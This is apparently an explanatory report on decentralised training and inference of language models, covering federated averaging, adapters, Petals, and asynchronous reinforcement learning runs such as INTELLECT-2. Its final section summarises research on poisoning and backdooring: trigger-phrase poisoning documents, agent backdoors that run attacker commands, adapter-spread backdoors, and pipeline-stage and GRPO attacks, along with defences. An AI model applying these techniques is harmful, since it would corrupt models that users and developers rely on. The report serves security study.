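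The training times in Decoupled DiLoCo exactly match a calculation that assumes new nodes join without delay. For example, doubling the computing power for half the work cuts the duration to 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 of the original. In practice, a new node must first copy the parameters and Adam's two running averages from a working node, and the others can keep training only if the copy arrives within 24 steps. For a 12-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers, the copy is 576 gigabits, which takes almost five minutes to send at 2 Gbps. Each step would therefore have to last at least 12 seconds for the new node to join without holding up the run.

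## What changes when the training data cannot leave its owner?

A company can lend idle chips to a training run for a few hours because any chip may train on any of the run's text. Hospitals, banks and phone owners can't pool their data this way, so the copy of the model on each owner's machine trains only on the records that owner holds.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, a Google paper written with phones in mind. A coordinator runs FedAvg in rounds.

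1. The coordinator picks a random fraction of the nodes, which this literature calls clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each chosen node trains the model on its own data, usually for one or a few passes in small batches.
3. The nodes send back their new parameters, and the coordinator averages them, weighting each node by its number of examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \sum_{k \in S} \frac{n_k}{n_S}\,\theta_k$$

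Here *S* is the set of chosen nodes, *θₖ* is the model that node *k* ends with, *nₖ* is the number of examples on node *k*, and *n_S* is the total number of examples on the chosen nodes.

Suppose three hospitals hold 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and one parameter of the shared model starts at 2.0. Local training moves it to 2.5, 1.8 and 4.0 respectively. The new shared value is the average weighted by record count, 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.44. An unweighted average would be 2.77, because it would count the smallest hospital equally, and that hospital's unusual patients moved its copy furthest. With batches of 100 records, the hospitals take 60, 30 and 10 steps per pass through their data, so a larger hospital can also gain influence because its extra steps move its copy further. A variant called FedNova corrects for this by scaling each update according to the number of local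 steps.

Training needs far fewer rounds of communication when each device trains on its own data before sending an update. McMahan and colleagues tested this with a next-word model trained on 10 million public posts, treating each of the posts' roughly 500,000 authors as a separate phone and choosing 200 per round. Federated averaging, which uses this local training, took 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when each phone sent a single gradient per round.

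DiLoCo uses the same loop but adds outer momentum, because Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly in their language-model tests. According to *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026), DiLoCo nodes also keep Adam's running averages from one round to the next, whereas standard federated methods reset them. Keeping the averages would not help a phone that joins only once, because it has no later round in which to use them.

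The larger difference is that hospitals cannot shuffle patient records among themselves before training, the way the owner of a shared pre-training corpus can shuffle its data. According to Cagnasso and colleagues, a shared corpus is the usual case for language models.

### Why unlike data pulls the copies apart

In the earlier example of drift, with errors of 3(*θ* − 1)² for node A and (*θ* + 1)² for node B, local training left the average stuck at 0 instead of the best value, 0.5. This happened because A's gradient at *θ* = 0 is −6 and B's is 2, so A raises the parameter while B lowers it.

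FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, adds a penalty for straying from the shared model. Node *k* minimises

$$F_k(\theta_k) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert \theta_k - \theta \rVert^2$$

where *Fₖ* is its own error and *μ* sets the strength of the penalty. The nodes drift less, but they also learn less per round.

SCAFFOLD, from Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, tries to cancel the drift instead of limiting it. Each node keeps an estimate *cₖ* of its own gradient, and the coordinator keeps the average of these estimates, *c*. Every local step with learning rate *η* then uses a corrected gradient:

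$$\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k - \eta\,(g_k - c_k + c)$$

In the example, the estimates at *θ* = 0 are −6 for A and 2 for B, and their average is −2. A's corrected gradient is −6 + 6 − 2 = −2, and B's is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, so both nodes now raise the parameter. The table shows the shared value when the nodes start from 0 and, in every round, train until their penalised error reaches its minimum or their corrected gradient reaches zero.

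| Method | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FedProx, *μ* = 2 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| FedProx, *μ* = 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

SCAFFOLD's estimates are as large as the model, so traffic doubles in both directions, and each node must store its own estimate between rounds. A phone that takes part once a month would be correcting with an outdated estimate.

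### How much the corrections help

Both methods did well in the papers that introduced them. Li, Sahu and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points when nodes differed greatly. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which federated averaging discards, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten characters on 100 nodes, each with data sorted by label. With five passes per round, SCAFFOLD reached the target accuracy in 152 rounds and federated averaging in 428, while FedProx had not reached it after 1,000. Karimireddy and colleagues had fixed the FedProx penalty at 1, and say that tuning it can help.

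Later comparisons are less favourable, especially to SCAFFOLD. *Med-MMFL* (Chhetri, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on medical images, records and text. In the 16 settings where the data were deliberately made to differ between participants, FedProx came first in seven, federated averaging in three and SCAFFOLD in two, though the winning margin was often a point or less. On one task, which matched chest X-rays to heart traces and blood tests, SCAFFOLD scored 12 per cent and federated averaging scored 33 per cent.

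SCAFFOLD has done similarly badly in other studies. In *FedVG* (2026), it reached 68 per cent on a COVID-19 image task where the nodes held very different data, against 87 for federated averaging and 88 for FedProx. *FedOAED* (2025) reports that it stalled near 20 per cent when each node held the lines of one Shakespeare character. Both papers propose rival methods, so their authors had little reason to tune SCAFFOLD carefully, but that alone is unlikely to explain the pattern.

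Khandelwal, Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *How Edge of Stability Hinders SCAFFOLD in Federated Optimization*, offer a plausible explanation of what hinders SCAFFOLD. The method uses the previous round's gradients to correct the current round's steps, which works only if gradients change slowly as the parameters move. In neural networks, they change faster as training proceeds, up to a level that depends mainly on the learning rate. SCAFFOLD's guarantees require that level to fall as nodes take more local steps, but in the experiments it did not. The correction was least accurate where the gradients changed fastest. The experiments used small image models on eight simulated nodes, so the explanation still needs testing on language models.

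The best recent result for the corrections comes from language models of a type called state-space models. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) reports that FedProx cut perplexity by 19 per cent relative to federated averaging when the nodes' data differed least, and by 34 per cent when it differed most. SCAFFOLD was slightly worse than federated averaging in the first case and 18 per cent better in the second. Most of the other methods tested did no better than federated averaging. FedProx seems worth trying because it adds no traffic and rarely does much harm. SCAFFOLD is risky unless the nodes are few, always present and hold very different data.

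### Phones and institutions

A federation of phones and a federation of hospitals can run the same algorithm, but they fail in different ways.

| | Phones | Hospitals or banks |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Up to millions, with a few hundred chosen per round | A few to several dozen, usually all in every round |
| Availability | Only while charging on unmetered Wi-Fi | Servers that can run all day |
| Upload speed | 1 megabyte per second or less, as McMahan and colleagues assumed | Office or data-centre links |
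| Accountability | Owners the coordinator doesn't know | Named organisations that can sign a contract |

Availability also affects what the model learns. McMahan and colleagues point out that speakers of American and British English plug in their phones at different times, so a single training round can miss one dialect entirely. Hospitals rarely drop out in this way, but if one of only five leaves, the federation loses a fifth of its members and perhaps all its data on one kind of patient. The coordinator can ask a hospital's staff to investigate updates that look wrong, but it can only ignore a phone that sends them.

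Google's Gboard keyboard is the best-known deployment of federated learning on phones. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz et al., 2019) describes its next-word model, which had about 1.4 million parameters and learned from 600 million sentences typed by 1.5 million users. Training took 3,000 rounds over five days, or 2 to 3 minutes per round. The model's first suggestion was right 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 13.0 per cent for the older word-counting model. The federated model also matched a similar network trained on a server. Between 6 and 10 per cent of phones dropped out of each round, so the coordinator invited about 30 per cent more phones than it needed.

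This was practical because the model was small. Its 1.4 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take about 6 seconds to upload at 1 megabyte per second. At the same speed, an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter would take almost four and a half hours to upload, and no phone has the 128 gigabytes of memory needed to train it.

One of the largest published efforts among institutions trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Pati and colleagues (2022), in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, report that 71 sites on six continents contributed scans from 6,314 patients. The model was 33 per cent better than one trained on public scans alone at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons target. This comparison shows the value of the extra patients, but not how much quality was lost compared with training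 on pooled scans, because nobody could pool them.

### Sending adapters instead of models

Most federated work on language models in 2025 and 2026 fine-tunes an existing model. The nodes usually freeze its weights and train only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), each frozen matrix *W₀* gets a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

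where *s* is a fixed scale. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Only *A* and *B* travel. Memory falls too, because frozen weights need no gradients or optimiser averages. An 8-billion-parameter model then needs about 16 gigabytes plus the adapter and working space, which one good graphics card can hold.

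Averaging adapters is less exact than averaging whole models. Suppose node 1 has *B* = 2 and *A* = 1, and node 2 has *B* = 4 and *A* = 3. Their corrections, *B* × *A*, are 2 and 12, which average 7, but averaging the factors first gives 3 × 2 = 6. FFA-LoRA avoids this error by freezing *A* at the same starting value on every node. This also roughly halves the size of each message, but it makes the adapter less flexible. In *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, Franklin (2026) trained both factors first and froze one only once progress slowed. This gave a lower loss than FFA-LoRA. Compared with FLoRA, another adapter method, it reduced traffic by 40.5 per cent and raised loss by only 0.0063.

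Other methods send only part of the adapter. Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026), in *FedLoVA*, noticed that adapters on the value projection matrices settle faster than those on the query projection matrices. Their nodes train both but share only the value adapters, which cut traffic by a factor of up to 7.8 with comparable or better results. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) reports halving the traffic on 7-billion-parameter models and still getting the highest average score, with each node working on a different language task.

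Whether adapters lose quality depends on the model. In *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning...*, Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Eight nodes each had five different tasks, and the table shows success rates in simulation across all 40.

| Model | Pooled data | Federated, usual parameters | Federated, adapter | Size of one update |
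|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 7.24 GB, or 0.24 GB with adapter |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.8% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 3.24 GB, or 0.77 GB with adapter |
| SmolVLA | 90.0% | 75.3% | 55.3% | 0.81 GB, or 0.08 GB with adapter |

The usual parameters are the whole model for π0.5 and SmolVLA, but only the part that produces movements for GR00T. For π0.5, the adapter cuts an upload at 60 Mbps from 16 minutes to about half a minute, with no measurable drop in score. SmolVLA, the smallest model, lost 15 points when trained federatedly and another 20 when only adapters were sent. Duan and colleagues link the difference to how well each model was pre-trained. Their federated scores are the best from each run, which slightly overstates performance, and with 400 trials per score, a half-point gap is too small to be meaningful.

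Neither FedProx nor FedAdam, which uses Adam as the outer optimiser, improved on federated averaging in these tests. Which parameters the nodes shared mattered far more. On real robot arms, training on pooled data still performed better than federated training, because the arms at different sites were calibrated differently, which the simulation had left out. Duan and colleagues also let each node keep part of the model private. This helped where pre-training was weak, but it left no usable shared model.

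*Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) reports that federated fine-tuning of language models on medical and financial questions came close to pooled training and beat training at a single institution. The paper comes from Sherpa.ai, which was testing its own federated platform and simulated the institutions by dividing up public data sets. In Chhetri and colleagues' medical tests, the best federated score was within a point of pooled training, or above it, on three of five data sets, 3 points behind on the fourth, and nearly 8 behind on the fifth, which consisted of chest X-rays and reports. Those are the best results from six methods and several ways of dividing the data, so a hospital that has to choose one method in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

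Adapters can still leak traces of private data, and the usual protections (encrypted averaging and added noise) have their own drawbacks. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) also shows that one node's poisoned adapter can spread a backdoor to nodes that never saw a poisoned example.

### Has anyone pre-trained a large model this way?

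Gboard shows that developers can train a small language model from scratch on private data that stays with its owners. There is no well-documented case of anyone doing the same with a model that has billions of parameters, though a group of banks that had done it might not announce it. *FedACT* (2026) includes federated pre-training among its tests, but as a benchmark for a training method.

Differences between owners' data are probably not the main obstacle. Douillard and colleagues sorted web text into clusters of similar documents and gave each DiLoCo node its own cluster. With eight nodes, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.08 when the text was divided at random. But the clusters all came from one public web corpus, and the nodes started from a partly trained model, so data as different as medical notes and bank records might be harder to combine.

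The amount of data is a bigger problem. At 20 tokens per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 160 billion tokens. Gboard's 600 million sentences would supply about 12 billion, even at a generous 20 tokens each. Few groups of institutions hold enough text to make up the difference, and an organisation has little reason to try if it can start from a capable public model and add its private data through an adapter.

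## Can running a model and reinforcement learning be spread more easily than pre-training?

After pre-training, developers improve a language model, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts at problems, and then run it for users. Both stages rely heavily on inference, which needs no gradients or optimiser averages, so a node needs about 2 bytes of memory per parameter instead of 16. A slow network is still a serious problem when a user is waiting for each word, but much less so when a training run is collecting answers in bulk.

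### One trip across the network for every token

A model generates text one token at a time, and each token must pass through every layer before the model can start on the next. If the layers are split across several machines, every token must cross every link between them. Training avoids this because the whole text already exists, so a single pass can carry thousands of tokens. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, conclude that generating text is therefore more sensitive to latency than training on it.

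Suppose ten machines each hold part of a model, the last one sends each new token back to the first, and every hop takes 50 milliseconds.

$$T_{\text{token}} = T_{\text{compute}} + \text{hops} \times \text{latency}$$

The hops alone take 500 milliseconds per token, so one user gets at most 2 tokens per second, however fast the chips are. More bandwidth would hardly help, because the activations for one token of a model as wide as GPT-3 take up only 24 kilobytes, which a 60 Mbps connection sends in about 3 milliseconds.

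Each machine is idle for most of that time and can serve other people. If each machine computes for 20 milliseconds per token and a token takes 700 milliseconds to go round, 35 users can share the pipeline. Each gets 1.4 tokens per second, for a total of 50. Batching raises the total further, because a machine can process tokens from several users in one pass. This takes little longer than processing one token, since most of the time goes into reading the layers from memory. Sharing and batching do not make any single answer arrive faster.

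### Petals

Borzunov and colleagues built Petals, in which volunteers each serve a few layers of a large public model and a user's computer finds a route through their machines. The table shows tokens per second for each user over 100 Mbps connections. The last column is for a user without Petals, whose single graphics card loads the model piece by piece from the computer's ordinary memory.

| Model and machines | Round trip under 5 ms | Round trip of 100 ms | One card, no network |
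|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, three T4s, 1 user | 2.29 | 1.57 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM 176B, three A100s, 1 user | 1.66 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM 176B, ten RTX 3090s, 10 users | 1.05 | 0.34 | 0.04 |

With three machines, the longer round trip added about 0.2 seconds to each token. Each token required four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, one from the user to the first machine, two between machines, and one back to the user. In a test over real connections, 14 machines in Europe and North America ran BLOOM at 0.83 tokens per second.

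The website for BigScience's *Petals* lists a speed of up to 6 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B. At that speed, each token takes about 167 milliseconds, which is enough time for three network trips of 50 milliseconds and almost no computing, so the machines used were probably few and close together.

Volunteers' machines also drop out in the middle of an answer. To process a token, each layer needs intermediate results from all the earlier tokens, and the results stored on a machine are lost when it disconnects. In Petals, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sent to each stage, so a replacement machine can rebuild what was lost. Borzunov and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model, generating 1,024 tokens. When 1 per cent of messages failed, Petals slowed from 10.7 to 2.2 tokens per second, while a system that started again after every failure had not finished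 after an hour.

Later work has improved how Petals assigns layers to machines and chooses routes. According to *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025), most of the gain is a shorter wait for the first token, when the machines process the whole prompt. The time for each later token falls less.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding reduces the number of trips. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts the guesses in order until it rejects one, then adds a token of its own. If the small model gave a token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*, the large model accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). A correction after each rejection keeps the output probabilities the same as if the large model had written every token itself.

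Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, give formulas for the saving. If the large model accepts *k* tokens per round, the computing time per token is *t₀*, and each token makes *h* hops of latency *t₁*, the time for *k* tokens is

$$T_{\text{plain}} = k\,(t_0 + h\,t_1), \qquad T_{\text{guess}} = k\,t_0 + h\,t_1$$

In the ten-machine example, *t₀* is 200 milliseconds and the hops take 500 milliseconds in total. Generating four tokens takes 2.8 seconds without guessing and 1.3 seconds with it, which raises the speed from 1.4 to 3.1 tokens per second. The formula leaves out the small model's own computing time. Four accepted tokens is realistic, since Song and colleagues measured 3.9 per round on a programming test.

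They report speeds up to 2.59 times those of ordinary generation. But their machines were connected by 100 Gbps InfiniBand, a data-centre network, and *DiFR* (2025) puts the usual gain from speculative decoding at 2 to 3 times even without long-distance links. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about slow connections, although the formula suggests that the method helps more as latency grows.

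The two models can also run on different machines. In *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding* (2026), the small model runs on the user's device and the large one on a server, so each round trip returns several tokens instead of one.

### Pooling home and office machines

Several projects have followed Petals. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists EdgeShard, which divides a model between local devices and the cloud, and exo, which links different home computers directly. It notes that these systems were not designed mainly for privacy, which matters because machines running part of a model may learn something about users' prompts.

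Machines in one building avoid most of the latency problem, because a hop over a local network takes about a millisecond or less. Slashdot's *Nvidia Launches Free Tool That Links Idle Computers* (2026) describes PAIR, which pools computers on a home network. Mesh LLM can also work over the internet. According to McKelvey's *Mesh LLM* (2026), it runs a request on the user's own machine or sends it to another that has the whole model loaded, and splits a model by layers only when it is too big for any single machine.

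Other companies want to pay people for the use of their idle graphics cards. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* describes two that were starting up in September 2026, Far Labs and Evolving Edge, and an established rival, Salad, which lists more than 60,000 active cards a day. Far Labs claims a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. Both newcomers offer smaller open models, and Tom's Hardware calls their profitability unproven. That doubt seems reasonable because data centres can also run small models cheaply, which limits what a host can charge, and some potential customers own a card that could do the job.

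For most people, a smaller model on one device is the better choice. A 32-billion-parameter model rounded to 4 bits takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 3090. The card reads memory at about 936 gigabytes per second, so it could produce at most 58 tokens per second, nearly ten times Petals' best figure for a 70-billion-parameter model. The gap matters more for models that reason at length before answering. A 5,000-token answer would take the card about a minute and a half at that speed, compared with 14 minutes at 6 tokens per second.

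The smaller model need not be much worse, either. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, scores within 0.2 points of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on two mathematics tests, but 5 points lower on a science test. Splitting a large model is most useful to people who need its broader knowledge and can wait, or for producing text in bulk. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project used pipelines across machines to generate training data in bulk.

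### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning needs text in bulk. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes a group of attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

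Different machines can generate attempts at a task without communicating with each other, and the finished text is tiny compared with a gradient. The large transfer is the new version of the model, which the training machines must send out after each round. If generation stops until the new version arrives, chips sit idle, which is a problem even inside a data centre. *Google Cloud time-slices accelerators for RL training* (Tarre, 2026) reports that chips were busy about 40 per cent of the time in early tests, because generating and training took turns. Google raised this to 70 per cent by letting another job use the chips during the gaps.

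Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes the wait by letting the workers keep generating attempts with an older version of the model while the training machines produce the next. The attempts are then slightly out of date, but any correct solutions among them are still correct.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used this method in INTELLECT-2, which it released in May 2025. The run started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a round as follows.

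1. Volunteers' machines, the inference workers, download the latest weights from relay servers.
2. Each worker attempts mathematics and programming problems that a fixed rule assigns to it, so it cannot pick easy ones. It scores its attempts and uploads them.
3. Trusted machines, the validators, check that the worker ran the right model.
4. A trusted central cluster takes 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems, trains on them in eight steps and publishes the new weights.

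Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights to all workers took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbps. The cluster had enough checked attempts 22 to 29 minutes later, depending on how long the answers were. A usable batch from a new version was therefore ready after 36 to 43 minutes, while a round of training took about 22 minutes. Workers stayed two versions behind, and the training chips were rarely idle. In an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on attempts from up to four versions back gave the same learning curve as fully synchronous training.

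The workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the training cluster, partly because the model learns nothing from some attempts. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the run discarded them and generated more until it had a full batch.

Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes. The number of people was probably much smaller, since Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors by name, at least one of whom is an author of the report. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, four RTX 3090s, with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, were enough to take part. But a typical home connection would have been too slow, because downloading the weights at 100 Mbps takes 83 minutes, the length of almost four rounds of training.

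| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

The gains are small. AIME has 30 questions a year, so even the 2.2-point gain equals less than one question. The model also did not learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, which was one of the run's two aims. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the starting model, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning. The run is good evidence that volunteers can supply the attempts, but it only weakly supports the claim that the training improved the model much.

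### Sending only the values that changed

Sending the full weights every round is the main remaining communication load. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 1 per cent of the values in the workers' 16-bit copy change in a typical reinforcement learning step. The training machines keep a more precise 32-bit copy and change each parameter by roughly 0.000001 per step. For parameters near 0.01, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.00006 apart, so only about one such change in 60 moves a parameter to a new 16-bit value.

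AuroraRL sends only the weights that changed and their positions. The workers get exactly the same weights as from a full transfer, so the method needs no error feedback. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cut each transfer 79-fold, from 16 gigabytes to about 0.2. In tests with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters in up to four regions, training came within 9 per cent of the speed in a single data centre with a fast network. Renting 16 chips from two providers cost $26 to $27 an hour, compared with $32 to $38 for a cluster with fast links.

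At the same ratio, INTELLECT-2's weights would shrink to about 0.8 gigabytes, which takes about a minute to download at 100 Mbps. The real saving would probably be smaller, because INTELLECT-2 took eight training steps between transfers, so more values would have changed. Even so, home connections could be fast enough.

AuroraRL's tests used rented machines rather than volunteers' machines. The largest run that Ruan and colleagues mention is Cursor's training of Composer 2, a trillion-parameter model. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, used chips in three regions because no single region had room for the training machines, the inference machines and hundreds of thousands of simulated work environments. The run kept going when some of these services failed.

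### Why Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 in one place

For its next model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used a single cluster of 512 H200 chips with 400 Gbps links. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) describe the set-up in *INTELLECT-3* but do not explain the choice. The delay in sending new weights over slower links was probably not the obstacle to spreading the work. At INTELLECT-2's 590 Mbps, sending 212 gigabytes of weights would take 48 minutes, or about two training steps, and the run accepted attempts made with weights up to eight versions old.

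Other parts of the run were harder to spread. A worker would have needed nine 24-gigabyte cards just to hold the weights. Before reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on example answers using all 512 chips. Their optimiser, Muon, has to gather whole matrices of gradients from many chips, and their first version of this exchange congested even the cluster's network. Many of the tasks required the model to run code, and over 4,000 isolated environments were open at once for programming problems alone. Strangers' machines would have had to host those environments safely or reach them quickly.

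Prime Intellect also had a commercial reason to prefer one cluster. Its *INTELLECT-3* (2025) announced that the company would offer the same training software as a hosted service, which became generally available in May 2026, according to Sacra's *prime intellect*. The company still spreads part of the work. According to *Prime Intellect*, a page by Nebius, one of its cloud suppliers, the company generates attempts on every cluster it can use and then trains on them centrally.

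That central part limits how far reinforcement learning can spread. INTELLECT-3 used 16 of its 60 reinforcement learning nodes for training and 44 for inference. At that ratio, a run on 100,000 chips would need about 27,000 in one place for training, more than the 16,384 that Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest splitting the training part too, by training several copies separately and merging them with a method like DiLoCo, but they had not tested whether this works for reasoning models.

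## How can a dishonest participant damage the model?

INTELLECT-2 checked strangers' work before training on it because a participant may have reasons to submit dishonest work. Some attackers want to stop the training. Others want to lower the model's quality by a few points, which can go unnoticed because nobody knows how well the undamaged model would have done. An attacker may also plant a backdoor that leaves the model behaving normally until a certain word or phrase appears. And if a run pays its participants, some will want the money without doing the work.

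How much harm they can do depends on what they control.

| The attacker controls | What they can corrupt | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|
| Their own training data | Their update, indirectly | The update still has to come from training on some data |
| Their own update | Every number they send | Any check on the update's size or effect |
| One stage of a pipeline | The activations and gradients they pass on, and their layers' weights | They may see neither the text nor the model's answers |
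| Many fake identities | Several updates at once | The cost of registering and equipping each one |

A dishonest participant can corrupt the data it trains on, which researchers call data poisoning, or the updates it sends, which they call model poisoning. Model poisoning is the stronger attack because the participant can send updates that no real training step would produce.

### One extreme value in an average

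Suppose five nodes each propose a change to the same parameter. Four honest nodes send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and the fifth sends 50. The plain average is

$$\frac{1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 50}{5} = \frac{54}{5} = 10.8$$

A dishonest node can distort an average by sending an extreme value. If four honest nodes each send 1.0 and an attacker sends 50, the average rises from 1.0 to 10.8. Adding more honest nodes does not help, because nothing limits the number an attacker can send. With 99 honest nodes, the attacker can produce the same average by sending 981. The median of the five values in the first example is still 1.0, which is why many defences start from the median.

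Pipeline nodes don't average their activations, so a corrupted message goes straight into the next node's computation. *SENTINEL* describes how a small error can grow from layer to layer and become obvious only several stages later, when an honest node appears to be at fault.

### Poisoned text

An attacker who can get text into the training data does not need to join the run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share, so a bigger data set gave no protection.

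A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's commands is more dangerous than one that produces gibberish, and harder to spot. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. For 92.7 per cent of test requests with such a path, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries. The figure was 52 per cent for a model of 1.7 billion parameters and 13 per cent for one of 0.6 billion. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

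A participant in an open run handles far more text than these attacks need. Each Covenant-72B node processed about 12 million tokens per round, and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents total 420,000 tokens, less than 4 per cent of that. However, averaging with other nodes would weaken the effect, and neither attack study tested decentralised training.

### Backdoors planted from inside the run

Biswas and colleagues had 16 nodes fine-tune a language model by swapping adapters with their neighbours, with no central coordinator. One node was an attacker that planted a backdoor meant to make the model refuse any request containing a trigger word. The worst-affected honest nodes ended up refusing up to 78 per cent of such requests, compared with 5 per cent when there was no attacker. Refusals barely changed for the first twelve rounds, then rose sharply as honest nodes averaged the poisoned adapter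 into their own and passed it on. Across four combinations of model and data, the attacker's direct neighbours refused an average of 48 to 63 per cent of requests containing the trigger. The researchers' defence, CHORUS, therefore tries to stop a bad adapter at those neighbours.

An attacker in a pipeline has less access, but Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (April 2026) that controlling one middle stage can be enough to plant a backdoor. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker held only the second stage and saw neither the text nor the answers. Before the run, the attacker prepared a backdoored version of that stage's layers, then gradually blended it in during training.

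The model's error on the finance data barely changed, but adding the trigger word to harmful requests cut the share of safe answers from 80 to 6 per cent. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked on about 60 per cent of harmful requests. When the attacker inserted the whole backdoor at the start instead, the same safety training removed it.

The test model was small, and the attacker knew both the starting model and how the run had divided it. It is reasonable to assume an attacker would know this when volunteers fine-tune a public model. The assumption fits pre-training less well, because the weights start out random and contributors see only their own slice of the model, so an attacker has no finished model from which to prepare a backdoor. The attacker in the test was also the only node in its stage, whereas in a system like SWARM, the other nodes in the stage would probably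 dilute its tampering.

In reinforcement learning, the reward usually depends only on the final answer and its format, so GRPO reinforces everything in a correct attempt, including any text unrelated to the solution. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested this in *Hail to the Thief* with four 1.5-billion-parameter models, one of them malicious, that trained on one another's attempts.

| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | Result within 100 rounds |
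|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase into their reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers |
| Get sums with 2 and 2 wrong | About 90% |
| Load the attacker's code library in their programs | Over 50% |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

The researchers' defences check whether the shared model would plausibly have written an attempt, or ask another model to judge it. They stopped every attack except the long answers. A long correct answer looks much like an honest one, so the only remedy the researchers found was to cap the length. INTELLECT-2's checks on its workers should also catch text inserted by hand.

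### Taking rewards without doing the work

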